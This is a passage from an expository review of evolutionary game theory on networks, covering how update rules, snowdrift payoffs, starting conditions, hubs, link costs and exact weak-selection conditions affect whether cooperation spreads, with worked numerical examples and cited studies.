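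Players can also choose whom to copy by a group's success. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules in which players choose a group and then copy one of its members. Under the first rule, they choose the group by its average payoff and the member at random. Under the second, they choose the group at random and the member by individual payoff. Under the third, they use payoffs for both choices. The paper gives the threshold for cooperation to win as a fraction of the average group size, so a value below 1 means that cooperation can win while the dilemma still exists. Averaged over five networks of political collaboration, the threshold was 0.10 when payoffs guided only the choice of group, 0.85 when they guided both choices, and 1.21 when they guided only the choice of member. On 12,082 small artificial networks, the threshold was below 1 in 99.69% of cases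 under group-based copying and in 0.02% under individual-based copying.

A group with more cooperators earns more on average, so choosing by group success leads players towards cooperators. Within a group, defectors earn more from the common pot, so choosing by individual success tends to undo the benefit. These thresholds, like those of the other models so far in this section, come from the limit of weak selection.

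### Stronger selection and the snowdrift game

Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation for many games when selection is stronger. The equation has a convenient form. Under weak selection, a game on a regular network behaves like the same game in a well-mixed population with altered payoffs. What a strategy earns against its opponent changes by an amount with two ingredients:

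- assortativeness, or how much more the strategy earns against itself than its opponent earns against itself,
- spite, or how much more the strategy takes from a meeting with its opponent than the opponent does.

Under birth-death and pairwise comparison updating, assortativeness and spite have equal weight. For a cooperator in the donation game, assortativeness is b − c and spite is −b − c, so b cancels when they are added. Under death-birth updating, assortativeness has k + 1 times the weight of spite, so b does not cancel.

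The same calculation applies to the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. If either shovels, both get home, which is worth b. Shovelling costs c, or c/2 each if both do it. The best choice is to do the opposite of the other driver, so a well-mixed population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With b/c = 1.25 and k = 4, the share of cooperators settles at:

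| Population and update rule | Cooperators |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 33% |
| Network, pairwise comparison or birth-death | 17% |
| Network, imitation updating | 55% |
| Network, death-birth | 70% |

The same network halves cooperation under one kind of copying and doubles it under another. Under pairwise comparison, the network lowers cooperation when b/c is below 1.5 and raises it when b/c is above 1.5.

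Simulations with strong selection had already produced such a contradiction. In 1996 Killingback and Doebeli found that a grid helped cooperators in the hawk-dove game, which is equivalent to snowdrift. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that a grid often reduced cooperation in snowdrift. They thought the game's payoffs prevented cooperators from forming the compact clusters they form in the prisoner's dilemma.

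Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, disagreed. Nowak and May's weak prisoner's dilemma lies on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, and neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly there, so cluster growth should not either. The results differed because Killingback and Doebeli had used the imitate-the-best update rule, while Hauert and Doebeli had used the replicator rule. The replicator rule is a form of pairwise comparison in which a player picks one neighbour and copies it only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to how much more it earns.

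The contradiction disappeared when Roca and his co-authors applied each rule to both games on a grid with k = 8. Under either rule, the grid raised cooperation at low T (the defector's payoff from a cooperator) and lowered it at high T, both in snowdrift and in games with similar payoffs. In snowdrift, the effect reversed at T of about 1.7 under imitate-the-best and about 1.15 under the replicator rule. The weak-selection formula for pairwise comparison puts the reversal at T = 1.5, so the network seems to do more harm in snowdrift when players respond strongly to payoffs.

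### One rule stands out

Roca and colleagues ran the same comparison over a range of games, varying T from 0 to 2 and S, the payoff of a cooperator facing a defector, from −1 to 1. They ran 100 simulations for each of the 1,681 combinations, with 10,000 players, half of them cooperating at first, on grids with 4, 6 or 8 neighbours and on random networks with the same degrees. Hauert had earlier concluded that grids often help cooperators almost regardless of the update rule. Roca and colleagues objected that Hauert's study had stopped after 48 rounds, whereas populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle.

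In their own runs, the replicator rule barely helped cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. The same was true of a version in which a player checks all its neighbours, and of a rule that copies in proportion to payoffs, with the player itself among those who can be copied. Only imitate-the-best raised cooperation substantially. The stag hunt, where the best reply is to do what the other player does, was the only game in which grids helped cooperators under every rule.

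These averages cover a square of possible prisoner's dilemmas, and donation games occupy only its diagonal. With mutual cooperation set to 1 and mutual defection to 0, a donation game has T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c). A benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2 lies at the harsh corner of the square (T = 2, S = −1), while all ratios above 8 lie within T < 1.14 and S > −0.14, about 2% of the area. On a network with k = 8, the rule b/c > k is met only in that small region, so an update rule could follow it and hardly change the average. The simulations are therefore strong evidence that most copying rules fail at moderate benefit-to-cost ratios, but much weaker evidence about high ones.

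(When they quote the weak-selection formulas, Roca and his co-authors exchange the labels of death-birth and imitation updating, which makes imitation updating look like the more favourable of the two.)

Under imitate-the-best on grids with 6 or 8 neighbours, the outcome depends largely on what happens at a straight border between cooperators and defectors. Cooperators advance there if T − S is below 2 for k = 6 and below 5/3 for k = 8. In the donation game, this means b/c > 3 and b/c > 4, which are half the thresholds for death-birth updating under weak selection.

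The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. It is 0 for a grid with 4 neighbours per player, 0.4 with 6 and 0.43 with 8. Grids and random networks gave similar results when players had 4 neighbours, but with 6 or 8, grids had a much larger effect than random networks, whether it helped or harmed cooperators. This settled another dispute, because researchers who thought clustering was irrelevant had used grids with 4 neighbours, and those who thought it was crucial had used 8.

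Triangles matter here because a defector who copies a cooperator on such a grid is already linked to some of that cooperator's neighbours. Those neighbours probably cooperate too, so they support the new cooperator from the start.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez later wrote, in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009), that networks promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when players use imitate-the-best. They qualified this in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), where players used imitate-the-best most of the time and the replicator rule with probability ρ. On a grid with k = 8, T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, each rule alone led to full defection, but mixtures over a wide range of ρ led to almost full cooperation.

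In that game a border cooperator earns 5 + 3S = 2.9 and the defector facing it earns 3T = 3.3. Under imitate-the-best the border does not move, because the defector earns more than the cooperators it touches and the border cooperator copies a higher-earning cooperator behind it. Under the replicator rule, a player at the border occasionally switches strategy, which makes the border uneven. At a kink, some defectors touch cooperators who earn more than they do, and under imitate-the-best these defectors then switch to cooperation one after another along the border. Rarely copying a random neighbour had a similar effect, so an occasional mistake can be enough to start the border moving.

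For small ρ, the condition for cooperators to advance changes from T − S < 5/3 to 2T − S < 3. In the donation game both conditions reduce to b/c > 4, so the mixture does not lower the required ratio. The extra cooperation appears in prisoner's dilemmas where a cooperator loses more to a defector than it would in the donation game.

### Starting with a few cooperators

Most of these simulations begin with half the players cooperating, which guarantees that some clusters exist. Under imitate-the-best, the starting share hardly matters as long as it is not too small. On a grid with k = 8, Roca and his co-authors found the same boundary between full cooperation and full defection whether a third, a half or two thirds of players cooperated at first. A two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to take over, and when a third of 10,000 players cooperate at random, there are about 27 such blocks.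 With 1% cooperating, such a block would appear in about one run in fifty million.

Most of the studies that had reported high cooperation used pairwise comparison under strong selection, and nearly all of them started with 50% cooperators. Dercole and colleagues used the same rule, also under strong selection, but started with 1% cooperators on grids and random networks with average degrees of 4 and 8. Cooperation disappeared at every benefit-to-cost ratio up to 5,000, with one exception.

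Such a large ratio makes no difference because the first cooperators help defectors. A lone cooperator always earns less than the defectors beside it. On a grid with four neighbours, two adjacent cooperators earn b − 4c each, which is less than the b earned by the defectors around them, whatever b is. A cooperator can earn more than the defectors beside it only when there are three in a row, because the middle one then earns 2b − 4c, which is more than b if b/c > 4. If ten cooperators start at random among 1,000 players, the chance that any three are connected is about 0.4%.

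Weak selection gets around this because a defector that compares itself with a poorer cooperator then copies it almost half the time. A cluster of cooperators can therefore form by luck, though it usually does not. Dercole and his co-authors conclude that network reciprocity cannot explain how cooperation gets started. Their test supports that conclusion for pairwise comparison, but it does not show whether cooperation can persist once it is common.

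The exception was a scale-free network in which the first cooperators were on the hubs, the few players with very many neighbours. Hubs are often linked to one another, so these cooperators began as a cluster. Even then, cooperation spread only when b/c was above 20.

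## Does it make sense to copy a neighbour who earns more?

The best case for copying successful people comes from economics. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, looked for a good rule for someone who knows almost nothing. His assumptions were:

- Everyone chooses repeatedly from the same set of actions, such as technologies or restaurants.
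- Each action has a random payoff between a known minimum and maximum, and the odds are the same for everyone.
- After each round, a person sees the action and payoff of one other person, and any two people are equally likely to see each other.
- Nobody knows the odds or remembers earlier rounds.

Schlag looks for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds and whatever other people are doing, and calls them improving. Every improving rule is imitative, because an action that a person has neither used nor seen might be the worst one available. The copying must also be proportional, meaning that the chance that one person copies another, minus the chance that the second copies the first, is a fixed multiple of the difference between their payoffs.

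Several rules meet this condition. Under the one Schlag recommends, people never copy someone who earned less, and they copy someone who earned more with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference. No improving rule raises expected payoffs by more in any situation, and among the rules that do equally well, people switch least often under this one.

Always copying whoever earned more is not an improving rule. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10. A safe action always pays 4, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 45% and otherwise nothing, averaging 4.5. If people always copy a higher earner, a safe player who sees a risky one switches 45% of the time, and a risky player who sees a safe one switches 55% of the time, so people drift towards the safe action even though it pays less on average. Under Schlag's rule the switching rates are 27% and 22%,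 so people drift towards the risky action.

Schlag's rule is the same as the replicator rule, which barely helped cooperators in the simulations by Roca and colleagues. In a large population where people observe each other at random, it approximately follows the replicator equation, so everyone ends up defecting in a well-mixed donation game. An individual who faces the same mix of others as everybody else is right to learn from other people's payoffs that defecting is better.

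### What a network changes

Schlag's result does not require people to see the whole population. In one of his examples, people sit on a circle and observe only their closest neighbours. On a network, however, people also play only with their neighbours, so the same action no longer has the same odds for everyone. Dercole and colleagues ask why anyone should copy a better-performing neighbour whose neighbourhood may be very different in size and composition. (Unequal neighbourhoods also break the symmetry of observation, since a player with one neighbour always looks at it, while a hub rarely looks back.)

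Suppose a defector with m cooperating neighbours looks at a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours, both of degree k. The cooperator's lead is

(nb − kc) − mb = (n − m)b − kc.

The first term comes from the cooperator's position, which nobody can copy. The second is the effect of the strategy itself.

Under weak selection, n − m averages zero for adjacent players. A player who compares its payoff with a neighbour's therefore correctly finds, on average, that cooperating lowers its payoff by kc.

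Death-birth updating compares two neighbours of the vacant place, for which n − m averages one. The comparison therefore overstates the payoff from cooperating by b. Cooperation spreads if this error exceeds the cost kc, which is the rule b/c > k.

### What happens to the copier

Dercole and colleagues use a two-by-two block of cooperators on a grid to illustrate the problem. With b = 5 and c = 1, a defector at the edge earns 5 and the cooperator next to it earns 6. If the defector copies the cooperator and nobody else changes, it still receives 5 but now pays 4, so its payoff drops to 1. Its four neighbours gain 5 each, including the cooperator it copied, whose payoff rises from 6 to 11.

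What happens next depends on the update rule. Suppose players revise one at a time and imitate the best. The copier keeps cooperating because its highest-earning neighbour is the one who now earns 11. But the defector next to the copier along the edge now touches two cooperators and earns 10, more than either of them, so it no longer has a reason to copy them. It switches to cooperating only after the original cooperator beside it gains a third cooperating neighbour elsewhere and earns 11. That switch raises the copier's payoff to 6. If players instead look at one random neighbour and copy it if it earns more, the copier probably goes back to defecting, since three of its four neighbours are defectors who earn more than its payoff of 1.

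A copier may also never recover. In a second example from Dercole and colleagues, a defector has a single link to a cluster of cooperators, and its other neighbours all defect. If everyone has four neighbours, the cooperator at the other end of that link earns 11. The defector copies it and drops from 5 to 1, and its other neighbours have no reason to follow. If it compares itself with one random neighbour at a time, it alternates between the two strategies indefinitely. Under imitate-the-best, it never stops cooperating and keeps earning 1.

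The copier does much better if everyone updates at once. Under imitate-the-best, all eight defectors at the edge of the block switch in the same round, and the cluster keeps growing. The table follows one of them, and also shows what it would earn if it alone refused ever to switch while everyone else kept imitating the best:

| Round | Original cooperator | Copier | Same player, if it always defects |
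|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 and later | 16 | 16 | 15 |

In round 2 the copier earns 4 less than a player who refuses to copy. Their totals are equal at 70 by the end of round 6, and after that the copier is ahead. A permanent defector earns so much that the player beyond it always sees defection doing best and never switches, so the defector never gets a fourth cooperating neighbour. Copying can therefore earn more in the long run, provided that the cluster is growing and the others strictly copy the top earner. Copying would still not be the best plan, because a player with four cooperating neighbours could earn 20 instead of 16 in any one round by defecting.

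Most of the gains from copying go to players other than the copiers. Total payoffs rise by 128 between rounds 1 and 2, from 64 to 192. The four original cooperators get 40 of this, defectors just outside the cluster get 80, and the eight copiers together get 8.

A defector who copies a cooperator always earns kc less at first than if it had kept defecting, and unconditional cooperation can spread only through such switches. The copier earns more than it did before switching once it has gained more than kc/b new cooperating neighbours, so one is enough if b/c is above k. But each new cooperator has also given up kc, and the copier would have earned more in that round if it had received the new help and still defected.

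### When nobody chooses

In biology, the update rule can represent reproduction. *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1996) describes tropical butterflies whose genes lead them to eat herbs that make them taste bitter. Bitterness lowers a butterfly's expected number of offspring, but birds that have eaten enough bitter butterflies stop hunting any with similar markings. Because the butterflies don't choose to be bitter, we can't ask whether they chose wisely.

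The same goes for death-birth updating when a player actually dies and a neighbour's offspring replaces it. A cooperating newcomer will have lower fitness than a defector would have had there, but it never had the option of defecting. In the lecture slides *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Dercole (2017) accepts that network reciprocity "works in biological networks" and limits the objection to social and economic networks.

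This reply seems decisive to me for genes, but it only covers rules that describe how the organisms reproduce. Birth-death updating is also a model of reproduction, and it never favours cooperators under weak selection. Whether network reciprocity operates in a given species therefore depends on how its members compete for space. The same formula can describe learning, but that alone doesn't mean the biological argument applies to people.

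### When players know too little

Eshel and colleagues also defend imitation among people. They argue that people may not know that they are in a game, who the other players are or what the payoffs are, but can often tell who is doing well. They admit that imitation "seems preposterous" at first, since it is easy to see that defecting has the higher payoff in a two-by-two game, but such games leave out this uncertainty. People usually give other reasons for what they do, but Eshel and colleagues suspect that many habits, such as burying the dead, begin as imitation and acquire their justifications later.

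Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, similarly argue that imitation is reasonable if people do not understand the game, cannot do the calculations or want to save effort. They point out that firms also practise it, through benchmarking and employee-of-the-month awards.

These are good reasons to imitate, but they depend on people lacking information. Schlag notes that if people know the payoffs and what everyone is currently doing, the best rule in his sense is best response, which in a donation game means defecting.

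Players must also fail to learn from their own payoffs. The model by Eshel and colleagues shows how demanding this assumption is. Players sit on a circle, and an altruist helps both neighbours. Each player compares the average payoffs of altruists and egoists among itself and its two neighbours, and adopts the more successful type. In donation-game terms, the main result requires b/c above 4. The population then ends up either with no altruists or with at least 60% altruists, in groups of three or more separated by small pockets of egoists.

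Some of these pockets alternate between one egoist and three. With b = 5 and c = 1, the two players on the outside of such a pocket always have one altruistic and one egoistic neighbour, so they earn 3 in rounds when they are altruists and 5 in rounds when they are egoists. A player who remembered the last two rounds would stop switching back to altruism. Eshel and colleagues point out that the cycles disappear if players revise their strategies at random times. Altruists still make up at least 60% of players in that case, but players still ignore their own experience.

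A player in a growing cluster can misjudge why its payoff rose. In the table above, the copier's payoff goes from 5 to 6, 11 and 16 after it starts cooperating. The copier could easily credit its own switch for a rise that came from its neighbours' switches.

Eshel and colleagues also found that cooperation in the circle model survives when players occasionally change type at random. A lone egoist among altruists does well, but the group of egoists that forms around it cannot grow beyond three. Three adjacent altruists among egoists can spread around the circle. If random changes are rare and the circle is large, the population therefore spends nearly all its time with at least 60% altruists.

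The result is less secure when each player has four neighbours. Altruists then survive if b/c is between 4 and 4.8, but between 4.8 and 5.33 the population ends up all egoist in the limit of very rare random changes. This happens because a lower cost allows altruists to survive in smaller groups, which a sequence of single changes can destroy. In a large enough population such a sequence becomes very unlikely, and altruists survive in this range too.

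Economists still use this model. In *Directed reciprocity subverts cooperation in highly adaptive populations* (2024), Herings, Peeters and Tenev simulated an extended version, taken from an earlier paper, in which some players help only one neighbour. They describe the circle as a metaphor and imitation as a heuristic, and note that egoism is the only strategy a rational player could justify. In their simulations, cooperation generally increased when players were more likely to keep their current strategy even when another was doing better.

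### Games in which the copier does not regret it

Much of the economic work on imitation among neighbours concerns coordination games, in which people do best by matching each other but some ways of matching pay more than others. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, placed imitators on a circle and found that the choice that pays most when everyone makes it can win even where another is safer for someone unsure what the neighbours will do. This requires players to interact with more than their immediate neighbours but not with everyone. *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* extends the result with more than 100,000 simulations, in which the highest-paying choice often won even when the conditions of the original theorem did not hold.

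The effect of imitation also depends on whether people can see beyond those they interact with. In *Contagion and efficiency* (2008), Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer let players observe some people with whom they did not interact, and the efficient action could then spread from a small group to the whole population. Their 2010 paper applies this idea to teams in which the lowest effort anyone makes limits everybody's result. If people see only those they work with, both imitation and best response lead to the lowest effort on any network. If they also learn of success elsewhere, imitation can lead to the highest effort, provided the network has enough separate neighbourhoods.

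Suppose a team member's payoff is the lowest effort in the group minus half the member's own effort. Members of a team where everyone makes effort 1 earn 0.5 each, and members of a team where everyone makes effort 5 earn 2.5 each. If only one member of the first team copies the second, that person's payoff drops to −1.5. But if all their colleagues follow, everyone earns 2.5, and anyone who went back to effort 1 would earn only 0.5.

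The copier takes an initial loss here too, but once the others follow, it has no reason to switch back. In the donation game, by contrast, a player surrounded by cooperators could still gain kc by defecting. These models therefore give good reason to imitate success in coordination problems, but little reason to do so in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Allowing for different circumstances

Sensible imitators might adjust for the fact that a successful person's situation differs from their own. Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016), in *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, give the example of a farmer who sees another farmer profit from hybrid maize but lives in a remote area where seed and fertiliser cost more. In their model there are two types of people, and each type does best with a different action. Besides the other person's action and payoff, an observer gets a rough signal of how much better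 or worse they themselves would do with that action. The signal is right on average. The observer switches with probability one half plus a small multiple of

observed payoff + signal − own payoff.

People who follow this rule are more likely than not to pick the better of two actions when they see both. But the population never reaches a point where everyone chooses correctly, because people mostly see whatever is common. Suppose the choice matters equally to both types, and as much as the model allows. Then everyone in a type that makes up less than a quarter of the population ends up taking the other type's best action. If the types are equally large, three quarters of each choose correctly. People who mostly observe their own type do better, but the other type then does worse. *Interaction and imitation with heterogeneous agents* (Cabo and García-González, 2020) studies a related case,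 in which two populations copy each other although the same strategies give them different payoffs, and calls the resulting equilibrium misleading.

In the donation game everyone has the same best action, so there is no minority to lead astray, but the correction still has a drastic effect. When a defector compares itself with a cooperator, the correction is b(m − n), the help the defector receives from its neighbours minus the help the cooperator receives. At the edge of the two-by-two block this is 5 × (1 − 2) = −5, which changes the comparison from 6 − 5 = 1 to 1 − 5 = −4. The corrected comparison is always −kc, whatever the neighbourhoods look like.

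A partial correction is enough to stop the copying. A defector at the edge of the block no longer wants to cooperate once it allows for more than a fifth of the difference in circumstances. The threshold rises to 60% in the most favourable case on this grid, where a defector with one cooperating neighbour looks at a cooperator with three. A player who knows b, c and k can make this correction without seeing the neighbour's surroundings. For example, a cooperator who earns 6 must have two cooperating neighbours, because 5n − 4 = 6 gives n = 2.

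## What changes when some players have many more neighbours than others?

The rule b/c > k assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in real social networks most people have a few contacts and a small number have very many. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco ran imitation models on scale-free networks, in which the share of players with k neighbours falls roughly as 1/k³. A population of several thousand then still has a few hubs with a hundred neighbours or more. Cooperators dominated across the whole range of payoffs the two tried, in both the weak prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift.

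They used a form of the replicator rule, which barely helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma when everyone has the same degree.

### Why hubs end up cooperating

In each round, everyone plays one game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. A hub, meaning a player with many neighbours, therefore plays many more games than the players around it. If the payoff from a game is typically positive, the hub earns more than its neighbours whatever its strategy, so they copy it and it seldom copies them.

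A cooperating hub's payoff rises when neighbours copy it, because each one becomes another cooperator who helps it, whereas a defecting hub loses a helper each time a neighbour copies it. With b = 2 and c = 1, a defecting hub with nine cooperating neighbours earns 18, but once eight of them have copied it, it earns only 2. If the remaining cooperator has five neighbours, all cooperating except the hub, it earns 3, so the hub can copy it and start cooperating. Hubs can therefore defect for a while, but once they cooperate, they tend to keep cooperating.

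Suppose a cooperating hub has 10 neighbours, nine cooperators and one defector. The defector has three neighbours, of which only the hub cooperates. With b = 2 and c = 1, the hub earns 9 × 2 − 10 = 8 and the defector earns 2. If the defector copies the hub, its payoff falls to 2 − 3 = −1.

The hub gains 16 more than the defector from having eight more cooperating neighbours and loses 10 by cooperating, which leaves it 6 ahead. The defector can copy the hub's strategy but not its neighbours. Unequal degrees are therefore another reason why a neighbour's payoff is a poor guide to one's own best action.

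A larger hub's payoff is even more misleading. If a cooperating hub has k neighbours and all but one cooperate, it earns (k − 1)b − kc, while the last neighbour, a defector helped only by the hub, earns b. Dercole and colleagues point out that the hub earns more whenever b/c exceeds 1 + 2/(k − 2), which is 1.25 for a hub with 10 neighbours and 1.02 for one with 100. So the ratio at which a hub can attract a defector falls as k rises, whereas the rule b/c > k requires a higher ratio.

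The hub has the most to gain from defecting, because the gain, kc, grows with the number of neighbours, k. With ten cooperating neighbours it earns 10, and it could earn 20 by defecting. It keeps cooperating only because it compares its payoff with those of neighbours who play fewer games.

### From the weak game to the donation game

In the weak prisoner's dilemma a cooperator loses nothing to a defector, so an extra neighbour never lowers a cooperating hub's payoff. In the donation game each extra neighbour costs the hub c. Suppose a defector earns T = 1.5 from a cooperator, and a hub with 10 neighbours faces the same defector as before. In the weak game the hub earns more than the defector if at least two of its neighbours cooperate. In the donation game with the same T, where b/c = 3, it needs five, and with b/c = 2 it needs seven.

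Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, varied both T and S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector, in populations of 10,000. On scale-free networks, a high T did little harm to cooperators, but a negative S still strongly discouraged cooperation. Cooperators did better on Barabási–Albert networks than on networks with the same degrees but random links. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard way to build scale-free networks, newcomers are more likely to link to players who already have many links. The oldest players therefore become the largest hubs, and many of them are neighbours, so cooperating hubs can support each other.

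Cimini and Sánchez ran a donation game with b/c = 3 on networks of 1,000 players with 10 neighbours on average. Under the replicator rule, and under the Fermi rule with few mistakes, most networks ended in full defection, and those with hubs kept only a small share of cooperators. In the weak game with the same T, cooperation on scale-free networks rose above its starting level of one half. Rules that favour the top earners more strongly, such as imitate-the-best, sustained some cooperation on every fixed network, with or without hubs. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* and the 2005 results give good evidence that hubs help cooperators, but cooperators take over almost completely mostly in games with a mild penalty for being exploited.

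An early response, *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, reported that the outcome depends strongly on the update rule. It also matters where cooperators start. Dercole and colleagues point out that a cooperating hub that imitates its neighbours keeps cooperating only if a significant share of them cooperate too. They also found that hubs help forward-looking conditional cooperators mainly when the first cooperators occupy the hubs.

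### Average payoffs and the cost of a link

If hubs succeed because they play more games, their advantage should shrink when players compare average payoffs per game, or when maintaining each link lowers a player's payoff. The table shows the effect of both changes on the hub and the defector from the example, with b = 2 and c = 1.

| What players compare | Cooperating hub | Defector | Hub's lead |
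|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Average payoff per game | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Total payoff, each link costs 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total payoff, each link costs 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Simulations match this arithmetic. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) found that scale-free networks supported more cooperation than grids when players compared total payoffs. When players compared average payoffs, scale-free networks supported cooperation much less, and for some payoff values they reduced cooperation. On a network where all players have the same degree, averaging divides every payoff by the same number and so only weakens selection.

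Maciejewski and his co-authors explain the difference using a star, in which one hub is linked to many players who have no other neighbours. With ten outer players, b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperating hub that averages its payoffs loses 0.1 for each outer player it helps, and that player gains 2. An outer player who cooperates loses 1, and the hub gains only 0.2, so under averaging nearly every player loses more by cooperating than it gives. On a large star, selection can favour cooperation under their imitation rule if payoffs are summed, but never if they are averaged.

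Maciejewski and colleagues therefore think networks should be compared using summed payoffs, under which everyone plays the same game. They concede that a hub may not have time to play all its neighbours between changes of strategy. So they ran another model in which players met one neighbour at a time and added up their payoffs until they copied someone, when their total returned to zero. If players met often between updates, grids supported cooperation about as well as scale-free networks. Players on a grid who happened to have had more encounters built up large totals and became hard to convert, much like hubs. This is further evidence that hubs owe their influence to the number of games they play.

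In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracted an amount h from every player's payoff for each link, to represent the time and communication needed to keep up a contact. This leaves the gain from defecting unchanged. On a network where everyone has the same number of links, it lowers all payoffs equally and so has no effect on who copies whom. On a scale-free network, the hubs lose the most.

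He simulated 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average, using the replicator rule and the weak prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 1 to each player before the link cost. The results were:

| Cost per link | Scale-free network compared with equal degrees |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Much more cooperation |
| 0.3 | More cooperation only for T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | More cooperation only for T up to 1.1 |
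| 1 | No advantage |

When the cost reached about 0.24, payoffs stopped rising with the number of neighbours and began to fall. Hubs then copied players with few neighbours, rather than the other way round. At a cost of 2 or more, about half the players were still cooperating after 5,000 rounds whatever the value of T, but only because players with few neighbours kept their initial strategies for so long, in some cases for more than 300,000 rounds. Masuda found qualitatively the same results with donation-game payoffs.

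The advantage starts to shrink once a link costs about a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, and it disappears when the two are equal. This result also reveals a hidden assumption in the original model. Under this rule, the choice of which payoff counts as zero matters only when players have different numbers of neighbours. On such networks, setting the payoff between two defectors to exactly 0 also assumes that a useless contact costs nothing.

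Splitting a fixed cost of cooperation among neighbours has the opposite effect. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares cooperators who split their cost this way with cooperators who pay the full cost for every neighbour. On scale-free networks, splitting the cost greatly increased the advantage of cooperators. Suppose each cooperator spends 1 in total and produces a benefit of 2, divided equally among its neighbours, and the hub's ten neighbours have three links each. The hub then needs only two cooperating neighbours to earn more than the defector, compared with seven when it pays for each link. It would also gain only 1 by defecting, instead of 10. Whether hubs help cooperation thus depends on whether the cost of cooperating rises in proportion to the number of neighbours.

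### An exact condition for any network

Under weak selection, copying is almost random, so a hub can be influential without high payoffs. With death-birth updating, if payoffs have no effect, a strategy that starts with one player takes over with a probability equal to that player's degree divided by the sum of all degrees. In a population of 1,000 with four neighbours on average, a hub with 100 neighbours has a 2.5% chance, against 0.1% for the average player. A defecting hub has the same advantage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) likewise found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that, under weak selection, a single cooperator is more likely to take over if it has more neighbours.

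It is harder to work out whether selection favours cooperation on average over all starting positions. Allen, Lippner and colleagues solved this problem in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) for every connected network, assuming death-birth updating, weak selection and averaged payoffs. Like Allen and Nowak's derivation for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, their method traces each player's strategy back through the players it was copied from. The lines of any two players eventually meet at a common source.

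Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average time until the lines meet for two players who are one, two or three random steps apart. (The first player is picked with a probability proportional to its degree, and a random walk may return to where it began.) Selection favours cooperation if t₃ is greater than t₁ and

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

These times also measure how long two players have different strategies before one strategy takes over. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with players two steps away and pays the cost for t₂ longer than they do. Its own neighbours are one step from it and its competitors' neighbours are three steps from it, so it receives help for t₃ − t₁ longer than they do. Cooperators do better if the extra help, b(t₃ − t₁), exceeds the extra cost, ct₂.

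For any particular network, one finds the times by solving a set of linear equations, one for each pair of players. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists the solutions for equal degrees: t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. With 100 players and four neighbours each, they are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold is 98/23, or 4.26, as in Chen's theorem. (t₂ is less than t₁ because a quarter of two-step walks end where they started, and there the time is zero.)

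On uneven networks the threshold can be far from the average degree. Allen and his co-authors give these values for networks built from stars with very many outer players:

| Network | Average degree | Cooperation needs b/c above |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 2 | no value is enough |
| One star whose outer players are also linked in pairs | 3 | 8 |
| Two stars with their hubs linked | 2 | 2.5 |
| Many stars with all their hubs linked to one another | 2 | 1.5 |

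Cooperation fails on a single star. When an outer player drops out, only the hub can replace it. When the hub drops out, the outer players compete to replace it, and since they all received the same from the hub, those who helped it have earned less. Cooperation can do better if the hubs of two stars are linked. Suppose one star cooperates and the other defects. If the defecting hub drops out, the competitors for its place are the cooperating hub, which earns nearly b − c per game, and outer players who earn nothing. If the cooperating hub drops out, the competitors are its cooperating outer players, who earn b − c each, and the defecting hub, which earns almost nothing per game. Cooperators have the advantage in both cases.

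Such networks are unusual. Allen and colleagues computed the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players from ten different models, several of which produce hubs. In 29% of the networks, no ratio was high enough to favour cooperation. In the rest, the threshold was above the average degree. The large advantage that scale-free networks gave cooperation in Santos and Pacheco's simulations does not appear here, where payoffs are averaged and selection is weak.

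Strong ties between pairs help cooperation far more. If each player has one partner with whom it interacts w times as often as with each of four others, and the population is large, the threshold is (w + 4)²/(w² + 4), which is 5 if w = 1 and 1.9 if w = 10. Close partners also copy each other more often in this model, so a cooperator's partner is usually a cooperator too. A hub has so many neighbours that it rarely interacts with or copies any particular one.

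The formula is exact only for weak selection, though in simulations with 100 players it remained accurate when cooperating cost 2.5% of fitness. There is probably no fast general method for strong selection, because the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Even under weak selection, the network with the lower threshold is not necessarily better for cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) notes that, on uneven networks, the threshold leaves out how much cooperators gain once b/c is above it.

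### When hubs revise differently from others

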